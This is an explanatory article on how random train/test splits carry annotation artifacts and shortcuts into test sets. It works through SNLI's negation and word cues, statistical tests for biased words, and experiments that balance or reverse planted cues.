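# Why randomly split test sets inherit the shortcuts of their training data

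## Held-out tests, shortcuts and the example task

In machine learning, a held-out test set is a portion of a dataset that researchers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure a model's performance. They usually make one with a random split. They collect a single pool of examples, each with its correct answer (the label), and randomly assign each example to the training set or the test set.

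Datasets often contain accidental correlations between surface features of the input and the label, and a random split puts these correlations in both the training set and the test set. A model can then use them to score well without doing the task the test's makers intended. Since about 2018, researchers in language processing have studied how these correlations get into datasets and whether choosing examples more carefully can remove them.

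### Why researchers hold data out

A developer wants to know how a model will do on inputs that nobody has collected yet. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define the generalisation error as the expected loss on a random future example. For a model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, this is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. Developers can't compute this expectation directly, so they average the loss over held-out examples. The average is a good estimate if the held-out examples come from $D$ and nothing about the model depended on them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly describes the hope that the test set will serve as a fresh sample.

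The training score cannot replace a held-out test, because a large enough model can memorise its training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so that nothing in a picture predicted its label. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test set, so only the test score distinguished the two cases. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels made the same predictions on the training examples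 but substantially different ones on unseen examples.

A random split is therefore meant to detect memorisation, and it works because it makes the training and test sets alike. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains that the two sets are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they share the same generating and sampling mechanisms, which researchers achieve in practice by randomising the split. But this also makes $D$ the collection distribution, the one a particular data-gathering process produces, which may differ considerably from the task people want to test.

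### The bamboo-sticks example

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

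*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an SNLI premise that makes a convenient running example: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Its three hypotheses follow.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
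| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | The premise leaves her motive open. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | She is selling them. |

The third hypothesis alone does not determine its label. It would be true if the premise described a woman giving sticks away, and could be true or false if the premise described a woman carrying sticks. But someone who had read a few thousand SNLI hypotheses would have noticed that workers often used negation when they had to write a false sentence, and would correctly guess "contradiction" without reading the premise.

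*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) measured the habit by computing the share $p(l|w) = \text{count}(w,l)/\text{count}(w)$ for each word $w$ and label $l$. SNLI's three classes are nearly equal in size, so the share would be about one third for a word that carried no information about the label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "No" occurred 31 times, and its share for contradiction was 0.84. Gururangan and colleagues also found that negation words strongly indicate contradiction, but they caution that even the most informative words are not very frequent, so no single word explains much of a model's score.

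The bamboo-sticks example itself is fine, since its label is correct and its sentence is ordinary English. Gururangan and colleagues say of the phenomenon in general that the fault lies in how the sample is distributed and can't be found by checking examples one at a time.

### Cues, shortcuts and ways to look for them

A *cue* is a feature of the input that helps predict the label. In the example task it is the word "not"; in other datasets it may be sentence length or a formatting habit. A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that uses a cue to score well on a dataset without doing the intended task, for instance "answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation". A dataset may contain cues that a given model ignores.

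*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, puts the same distinction into symbols. Let $T$ be the task in the instruction, $U$ the visual information that the task requires, and $Z$ an irrelevant visual detail. The detail is a cue if $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$, that is, if knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $T$ in the training data. The intended policy chooses its action from $U$ and $T$, while a shortcut policy uses $Z$ in place of $T$.

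An *annotation artifact* is a cue that comes from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. The "not" is one, since nothing about English makes negated sentences false. Other cues have natural causes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows usually stand on grass, so grass in a photograph predicts the label "cow" however carefully people did the labelling. Some cues are arguably legitimate. For example, "animal" in the hypothesis often generalises "dog" in the premise, and a model that has picked this up has learned something about inference. Which cues count as faults therefore depends on the task one means to test. For NLI, Poliak and colleagues propose that the answer should at least depend on both sentences, which seems hard to dispute.

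One check is to train a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. If this model is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses alone carry information about the labels. This happens on SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model gets about two thirds of the answers right.

A hypothesis-only baseline that succeeds reveals cues in the dataset, but it doesn't show that a model given both sentences relies on them, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes clear. A baseline that fails doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI in which the hypothesis has a boy crying and the premise has a child smiling at a camera. A model given only the hypothesis predicts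 the wrong label, because other crying boys in the training data belong to entailed pairs. When the last noun of the premise, "camera", is added to the input, the model gets the answer right. That pattern is still trivial, but a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it.

The experiments on these questions use models of very different power. A bag-of-words classifier, such as the fastText program that Gururangan and colleagues used, predicts the label from the words or short word sequences in a text and otherwise ignores their order. A linear classifier on embeddings predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, the list of numbers that a previously trained network turns the text into. RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and released in 2019. Researchers fine-tune it by adjusting its weights on labelled examples of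 the task.

The other main tool is the *out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test*, a test set that researchers collect independently of the training data or deliberately change so that its cues differ. For the bamboo-sticks premise, they could add the hypothesis "The woman is not alone", which contains "not" but is entailed, and "Everyone on the dock is silent", which contains no negation but is a contradiction. The negation rule gets both wrong. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, automatically built whole test sets, which they called stress tests, to probe particular weaknesses of NLI models.

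Testing a model on an independently collected dataset isolates shortcuts less precisely than deliberately changing the test examples. A neural network that Bowman and colleagues tested scored 77.6% on SNLI's own test set but 46.7% on SICK, a separately built NLI dataset. They suspected that the drop was partly due to subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the labelling task, so it can't all be attributed to shortcuts. A second dataset can also miss shortcuts, because it tests for a cue only if the cue behaves differently there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined datasets that earlier work had used as o.o.d. tests for SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset. Models trained on most of those other datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, or more.

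### Overfitting, leakage and inherited shortcuts

A test score can mislead for several reasons, and people often run three of them together.

| Fault | What the model has picked up | Does a clean random split reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Noise in one training sample | Yes, the test score falls below the training score |
| Leakage | Test items, or near-copies of them, that were in the training set | No, the split must exclude it beforehand |
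| Inherited shortcut | A real regularity of the whole collection | No, the test score stays high |

Overfitting means fitting patterns that hold in a particular set of training examples but would not hold in the next batch. SNLI's first results include an example. Bowman and colleagues built a classifier with features for individual words, word pairs and combinations of words across the two sentences. It scored 99.7% on the training set and 78.2% on the test set, so 21.5 points of the training score did not carry over. Treating the 10,000 test pairs as independent gives the test score a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so chance in the split can't explain the gap.

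The check weakens if researchers reuse the same test set many times and keep whatever scores best on it, because their models then depend on the test data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) looked for this effect by building new test sets for two image datasets, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later models had mainly adapted to the old test items.

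Leakage raises the test score, so the split does not reveal it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 4.6% of the validation examples in C4, a large web-text corpus, and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a news corpus, had approximate duplicates in the training set. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, found similar overlap in several public language datasets and warned that it leads people to mistake memorisation for generalisation. Publishing test items can cause leakage years after the split. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, keeps 112 of its 142 items private on the grounds that published items end up in the training data of later models.

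A careless random split can also cause leakage. If the examples come in groups, such as several records from one patient, splitting by individual record puts related records in both the training and test sets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends splitting by group instead. Bowman and colleagues had already done this with SNLI, where each caption occurs in only one part, so the three bamboo-sticks hypotheses stay together. A "clean" random split keeps such groups whole and has no duplicates shared between the training and test sets.

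Some writers use "leakage" more broadly. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which traced leakage through 329 papers in 17 fields, includes spurious relationships that arise from how people collected the data. Under that definition, SNLI's negation pattern would also be leakage. The narrow sense is more useful here because the two problems need different remedies. Deleting duplicates removes leaked items but leaves the negation pattern in place.

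Inheriting a shortcut involves no copying and doesn't require noise. If the same workers had written another half a million pairs under the same instructions, negation would presumably have correlated with contradiction again. More data of the same kind therefore helps little, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities do not disappear as datasets grow. They also built a toy example in which the training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the positions varied.

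*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an even simpler example. The task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts only those two strings is always right on that domain but fails on 000111.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on fake-news and sarcasm detection, warns that the standard test on a random fifth of one dataset cannot detect a shortcut that is equally common in the training and test data. On SNLI, the split revealed the 21.5 points of accuracy that the word-based classifier lost between training and test. The remaining 78.2% relies on rules that hold across the whole dataset, and the split cannot separate the rules about inference from the rule about "not".

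## Why a random split puts the same cue on both sides

A random split gives the training and test sets the same cues. This follows from elementary sampling theory and requires no assumptions about language or how the model works.

### What the split does to one cue

Suppose a team collects $N$ items and randomly picks $m$ of them for the test set. A cue occurs in $K$ of the items, and $K_y$ of those have the label $y$. Every item has the same chance, $m/N$, of landing in the test set, so on average the test set contains $Km/N$ items with the cue, and $K_y m/N$ of these have the label $y$. The ratio of these averages is $K_y/K$, the same as in the whole collection, and the same calculation gives the same ratio for the training set.

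Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items with two equally common labels, "yes" and "no". The cue occurs in 500 items, and 400 of those (80%) are "yes". A random 80/20 split puts about 400 cue items in the training set and about 100 in the test set, with an expected "yes" share of 80% in each. The share in the test set varies by chance with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$, or 4 points. The cue would be useless there only if the share fell to 50%, which is 7.5 standard errors below 80%, so repeating the split with a new random seed won't make it useless.

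A model that answers "yes" whenever it finds the cue gets about 80 of the 100 cue items right, where guessing would get 50. The 30 extra correct answers raise its score on the 2,000-item test by 1.5 points. A dataset can contain many such cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model, reached 61.6% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%.

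### What the test score estimates

The same reasoning applies to the whole score. Let $f$ be a fixed model, meaning one that may depend on the training data but not on the test items. Each test item is a draw from the collection distribution $D$, so the model gets it right with probability $A_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$. The test accuracy $\hat{A}$ is the average of $m$ such results, and its expected value is also $A_D(f)$. Dividing the items by whether they contain the cue $c$ gives

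$$A_D(f) = P_D(c)\,P_D(f \text{ right} \mid c) + P_D(\text{no } c)\,P_D(f \text{ right} \mid \text{no } c).$$

In the example, a model that follows the cue has $P_D(f \text{ right} \mid c) = 0.8$. For the same model, this probability would be 0.5 if the cue appeared equally often with both labels and 0.2 if the correlation were reversed.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far $\hat{A}$ is likely to stray from $A_D(f)$. For $m$ independent test items,

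$$P\big(|\hat{A} - A_D(f)| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2m)}$. With 10,000 test items, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014, so the score is within about 1.4 points of its true value with at least 95% confidence. With 2,000 items the margin is about 3 points.

"True value" here means accuracy on the collection distribution. The inequality holds whatever $D$ looks like and however the model reaches its answers, even if it relies entirely on cues. A million test items would narrow the margin to about 0.14 points but would not bring $A_D(f)$ any closer to accuracy on the intended task.

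The guarantee requires a fixed model for a different reason. If a team scores 100 models on the same 10,000 items and reports the best, the guarantee has to cover all 100 at once, which widens the margin to about 2 points. The wider margin accounts for choosing among models on the test set, but not for shortcuts.

### A model of biased collection

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple model of how cues arise while people collect data. It starts from an ideal distribution in which half of the items containing a given word have label 1 and half have label 0, so the word carries no information about the label. A person draws an item from this distribution. If it contains the word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Any item not rejected goes into the dataset.

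A worker who needs a true sentence for the bamboo-sticks premise could write "The woman is not alone". Most workers probably think of a sentence without negation instead, which has the same effect on the dataset as considering the negated one and rejecting it. Gardner and colleagues offer this rejection model as a first approximation to the result of many kinds of human bias, not as a description of how people work.

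The formula takes only a few steps. Let $f_w$ be the share of items in the ideal distribution that contain the word. A draw yields an item with the word and label 1 with probability $f_w/2$, and the person always keeps it. A draw yields an item with the word and label 0 with probability $f_w/2$ too, but the person keeps it only with probability $1-r$. Rejected items leave no trace in the dataset, so

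$$P(\text{label 1} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{f_w/2}{f_w/2 + (1-r)f_w/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The word's frequency cancels out. With $r = 0$ the share is 50%. With $r = 0.1$ it is $1/1.9$, or about 52.6%, and with $r = 0.5$ it is $1/1.5$, or about 66.7%. The 80% cue in the earlier example corresponds to $r = 0.75$.

More data from the same process does not bring the share back to 50%. Among $n$ items that contain the word, the observed share $\hat{p}$ has mean $p = 1/(2-r)$ and variance

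$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

(*Competency Problems* prints this formula with the factor $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$ squared. That must be a slip, since at $r=0$ it would give $1/(16n)$, whereas the variance for a fair coin is $1/(4n)$.) For $r = 0.5$, the standard error is 4.7 points with 100 occurrences and about 0.5 points with 10,000. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the share, which is still 66.7%.

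If the team splits the dataset randomly, both parts come from this biased process. Gardner and colleagues note that a model can exploit the resulting artifacts on an i.i.d. test set but will fail on data from the ideal distribution. The team has to change the process to remove the bias. Recruiting more annotators helps only to the extent that different people's biases are uncorrelated.

### Finding the cues with a z-test

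To look for biased words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues test the hypothesis that $r = 0$ for each word in turn. Let $p_0$ be the share of a label that one would expect without bias, which is 1/2 for two balanced labels and 1/3 for three. They compute

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

A large $z$ means that chance would rarely produce such a big departure from $p_0$ in $n$ occurrences.

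Gururangan and colleagues, among others, had earlier ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is $\log\big(\hat{p}(y \mid w)/\hat{p}(y)\big)$ for a word $w$ and a label $y$. When the labels are balanced, the denominator is the same for every word, so the ranking depends only on the share $\hat{p}(y \mid w)$, not on how often the word occurs. The table below compares the two measures for three balanced labels. The figures for "nobody" and "no" use counts that Poliak and colleagues reported for SNLI, and the other two words are invented.

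| Word | Occurrences | Share of its commonest label | PMI (natural log) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word seen once | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| "nobody" | 52 | 100% | 1.10 | 10.2 |
| "no" | 31 | 84% | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| A very common word | 50,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 12.6 |

PMI ranks the word seen once level with "nobody", so people who use it also need a frequency cutoff, and there is no principled way to choose one. It ranks the very common word last, although that word has the strongest statistical evidence of bias in the table. The word's lean is under 3 points, but chance would almost never produce a lean that large over 50,000 occurrences. Because the word is so common, even a small lean can affect many predictions.

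If you test thousands of words, some will have large values of $z$ by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, the approximate number of words in SNLI's vocabulary. This puts the threshold near $z = 5$. With two balanced labels, a word that occurs $n$ times then counts as an artifact if the share of its occurrences with the same label exceeds $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{2\sqrt{n}}$. That share is 75% for a word that occurs 100 times and 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times.

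This explains why larger datasets show more artifacts. The expected share for a word with $r = 0.1$ is only 2.63 points from 50%, so it does not reach the threshold until $n = (5/(2 \times 0.0263))^2$, or about 9,000 occurrences. A word with $r = 0.5$ needs only 225. Under the model in *Competency Problems*, a larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect but does not change the expected share. The paper describes realistic datasets as deviating further from the ideal as they grow, which could suggest that the bias itself gets worse.

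Gardner and colleagues also ran the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training set, for comparison with a filtered dataset, and found many fewer artifacts than in the full set. But the same workers had written the examples in the smaller sample, under the same instructions. In the two-label example, a word with 9,000 occurrences in the full dataset would have about 2,200 in the sample, and its $z$ would drop from 5 to about 2.5. The word would pass the test as unbiased, although a model could still learn its lean toward one label.

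On the full SNLI dataset, the test flagged far more words than a PMI ranking would suggest, including many that don't look like giveaways. The word "there" had the highest value of $z$ for entailment. "For" and "to" had the highest values for the neutral label, possibly because a neutral hypothesis often adds a purpose, as in "to help provide for her family".

### Whether models pick up the weak cues

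A significant $z$ shows that a dataset contains a cue, but a trained model may not rely on it, as *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also notes. Gardner and colleagues examined two models to find out whether they had learned the weaker cues. They used ALBERT, a compact pretrained language model, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset.

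They took the words occurring at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which it had the highest $z$. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it gave to the label.

| Model and dataset | Label | High-$z$ words minus low-$z$ words |
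|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SNLI | Entailment | +14.7 points |
| ALBERT, SNLI | Contradiction | +12.5 points |
| ALBERT, SNLI | Neutral | +7.9 points |
| RoBERTa, RTE | Entailment | +2.2 points |

A single word with no context should give no information about whether one sentence entails another, so differences of 8 to 15 points are substantial. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on RTE to its size, about a hundredth of SNLI's. This is plausible, but the two rows also use different models, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of data. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a full sentence. The probe is decent evidence that ALBERT had learned the associations, but weaker evidence about how many SNLI answers depend on them.

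### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Under the z-test, any departure from $p_0$ counts as a fault. This rests on the strong premise that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. Gardner and colleagues call such tasks "competency problems" and argue that all simple correlations in them are spurious.

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that a review containing it is more likely to be positive, and that a system built just to sort reviews should use this correlation. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They say that a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment has to remove the correlation.

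Even *Competency Problems* makes an exception. In a second experiment, the task was to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"), and the features were verb-preposition pairs. Gardner and colleagues concede that the strong correlation for "have" with "of" is not an artifact, because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in English. So at least some simple features do determine the answer, and someone who knows English has to identify them.

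Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, turns this objection into a small formal example. Each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb phrase that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("delicious"). By construction, the sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though swapping it for "sushi" in any sentence leaves the label unchanged. The correlation is spurious and would not hold among reviewers with different tastes.

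"Delicious" also predicts a positive label, for another reason. People usually express praise without negating a negative word, so positive sentences contain more positive adjectives. "Delicious" would be uninformative only if writers used negation in a way that made positive adjectives equally common in positive and negative sentences. Eisenstein considers this vanishingly unlikely in real language, even if no one is biased. If writers did negate exactly half of the sentences under each label, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" would predict the label alone, although changing either one would flip the sentiment. He concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation is not sufficient, and that identifying which correlated features are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

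In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) call "amazing" a genuine feature because it reflects something real about the world. They add that readers need such defaults when the context is incomplete. They also show that removing every single-word correlation would not make a dataset safe from shortcuts. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and the set meets the condition of a competency problem. A model can still get all four phrases right by memorising word pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

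These objections seem right to me as far as they go, but they leave most of the derivation untouched.

The sampling argument does not depend on the premise. It applies to both "delicious" and "pizza", since each appears in the same proportions in the training and test sets. Hoeffding's bound also holds regardless of why a model is right.

The rejection model uses the premise in one place, the starting share of 1/2. If the share without bias is some other value $q$, the same steps give

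$$P(\text{label 1} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-r)}.$$

The bias still does not depend on the number of items, so collecting more data from the same process preserves it. The z-test cannot distinguish $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.75$ from $q = 0.8$ and no rejection, because both can give an observed share of 80% and they produce identical data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) states more generally that, with a single observational corpus, no statistic computed from the text, the feature and the label can determine which path an association takes. In practice, people decide by what they expect a model to use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers often call a correlation spurious when the features a model relies on differ from those its developers consider relevant.

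The "not" in the bamboo-sticks example shows why the judgement can be awkward. Deleting it from "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" changes the label, so the word matters to the answer, unlike "pizza". Eisenstein notes that neither the statistical nor the causal criterion singles out negation as a fault. The objection to the negation rule is that an NLI answer must depend on both sentences.

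### Experiments that change only the test set

Researchers can check the sampling argument by planting a known cue in the training data and varying how it relates to the labels in the test data. In a *matched* test set, the cue goes with the same labels as in training, which is what a random split would produce. In a *balanced* set, the cue is independent of the label, and in a *reversed* set, it goes with the opposite label.

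In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in breast MRI data used to train a network to detect slices containing a tumour. In the training and validation data, they took tumour slices only from patients scanned at one magnetic field strength and tumour-free slices only from patients scanned at another. Their test set used both tumour and tumour-free slices from 150 randomly chosen patients, so field strength revealed little about whether a slice contained a tumour. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 99% on the validation set and 52% on the test set. When trained on the same number of patients without a planted cue, it scored 75% and 77%. The result held when they repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. They report that people cannot tell scans at the two field strengths apart by eye, so inspecting the images would not have exposed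 the problem.

Random splitting keeps the split itself from adding spurious correlations, but it preserves those already in the collection. *SpurBreast* describes it more broadly, as a way to prevent spurious correlations from arising. The paper's results for other cues also show that a model doesn't always rely mainly on a cue that correlates perfectly with the label. When ethnicity separated the labels just as completely, ResNet-50's score fell only from 85% to 72%, presumably because ethnicity is harder to detect in a scan.

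Two studies from 2026 used a weaker cue, which agreed with the label in 95% of training items, and included tests with the cue reversed. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open-weight language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a closing sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, they classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, and the cue was gender. All three test sets used the same solutions or biographies and differed only in the cue.

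Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on three sets of images. They made stroke thickness a cue for handwritten digits, the patient's sex a cue for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and a faint image filter a cue for drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans. Their test sets either balanced or reversed the link between cue and label, and none kept it as it was in training.

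Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the model ranks the negative item higher more often than not. The first row of the table is a calculation for a model that uses only a 95% cue.

| Task | Cue | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue alone (calculated) | Any 95% cue | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
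| Maths grading (Matton and colleagues) | Stated opinion | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Occupation (Matton and colleagues) | Gender | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Chest X-rays (Müller and Berens) | Sex | – | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Eye scans (Müller and Berens) | Image filter | – | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Digits (Müller and Berens) | Stroke thickness | – | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The language-model figures are averages over the six models, fine-tuned on the full text of each example. On maths grading they are close to those of the cue alone, so the matched score of 0.961 reflects almost no ability to check a solution. Part of this predates fine-tuning, since the same models already tended to agree with the stated opinion and scored 0.948, 0.549 and 0.113 on the three sets without it. The occupation task gives clearer evidence of the training data's effect. Before fine-tuning, scores fell only from 0.814 on the matched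 set to 0.762 on the reversed set, but after it they fell from 0.988 to 0.271.

The image results vary more. Digits are easy enough to recognise that the network performed almost as well when the stroke-thickness cue was reversed, whereas the X-ray network fell below chance. The eye-scan figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across five training runs. Müller and Berens also trained each network to predict the cue as a second task, which may have made the cue easier for the network to use than it would be in an ordinary classifier.

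Reliance on the cue also grew with its strength. When Matton and colleagues trained on occupation data in which the cue agreed with the label 50%, 75% and 95% of the time, the scores on the correspondingly reversed test sets were 0.949, 0.878 and 0.271. The 75% cue lowered the score only modestly here, but on maths grading it lowered the score to 0.380.

Matton and colleagues also fine-tuned models on balanced data. On maths grading, these scored 0.707 on the matched set, 0.703 on the balanced set and 0.688 on the reversed set. They were much better at judging solutions than the models trained with the cue, but a developer who had only the matched set would have chosen the models trained with the cue, because those scored 0.961 on it.

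## How task instructions write cues into the data

The cues in SNLI arose unintentionally, because about 2,500 people had to write the same three kinds of sentence over and over, and the quickest way to write each kind produces recognisable patterns.

### Three captions at a time

Bowman and colleagues collected SNLI on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The labels were balanced because every worker had to write all three kinds of caption (true, maybe and false) for each photograph. Workers wrote an average of about 228 sentences each, or 76 sets of three.

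This arrangement did not reward subtle sentences. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length, and they noticed that workers kept their hypotheses about as short as they could while still making the judgement clear. Most hypotheses were about seven words long, while the premises averaged 14. In a few cases workers submitted the same sentence for many different captions. The project's FAQ page forbade this, but workers could still follow the same pattern while writing a new sentence each time.

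Suppose the caption describes a man playing a guitar on a beach. For the true sentence, the worker can replace the specific words with general ones and write that a person is playing an instrument outdoors. For the sentence that might be true, the worker can add a reason, such as "to impress his friends". For the false one, the worker can write "Nobody is playing music" or "The man is sleeping". These strategies work for almost any photograph. The bamboo-sticks hypotheses fit the same pattern. "At least three people" leaves out the sexes and the exact count, "to help provide for her family" adds a purpose, and the false sentence contains "not".

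Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, counted how often words and short phrases in SNLI's training hypotheses appeared with each label. The last column below shows what percentage of the hypotheses containing each word have the label in that row. If the word were not a cue, this would be about 33%.

| Label the worker had to write for | Quick recipe | Words it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
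| Entailment | Replace a specific word with a general one | "outdoors" 78.8%, "instrument" 74.4%, "animal" 68.5% |
| Neutral | Add a purpose, a cause or a detail | "vacation" 91.0%, "winning" 89.9%, "favorite" 88.7% |
| Contradiction | Deny the scene or put something incompatible in it | "Nobody" 99.7%, "cats" 93.4%, "naked" 88.7% |

Phrases can be even stronger cues. A hypothesis containing "A human" is entailed 96.4% of the time, but one containing "tall human" is neutral 99.7% of the time. Workers seem to have first generalised "man" or "woman" to "human", then added a height the caption didn't mention when they needed a neutral sentence.

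What people photograph helps explain the contradiction words. Poliak and colleagues found that three of the ten words most strongly tied to contradiction were "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". Most captions describe somebody doing something, so saying that the person is asleep contradicts the caption. Cats probably appear because so many of the photographs show dogs, as Gururangan and colleagues suggest. A caption about a dog doesn't strictly rule out a cat, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* points out that reasoning about captions usually involves treating them as complete, so anything important they leave out counts as absent.

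To check their data, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but the check could not have revealed the recipes workers used to write the sentences.

### What the hypotheses give away

To measure the effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. They did the same with MultiNLI, a later dataset that used much the same writing task with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other genres. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set with the same genres as its training data and a "mismatched" one with different genres.

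| Test set | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results, and Liu and colleagues later used fastText to get 67.2% on SNLI and 53.7% on matched MultiNLI. Changing the genre of the premises, from the matched to the mismatched set, lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than two points, which suggests that most of what it had learned came from the writing task and not from the subject matter.

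Gururangan and colleagues report that two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI can be classified from artifacts. Those figures overstate the role of artifacts a bit, since the classifier gets some answers right by luck. If we assume that it either recognises a giveaway or guesses the most common label, it recognises a giveaway in about half of SNLI and 29% of matched MultiNLI. This model is crude, but half is probably a fairer summary for SNLI than two thirds.

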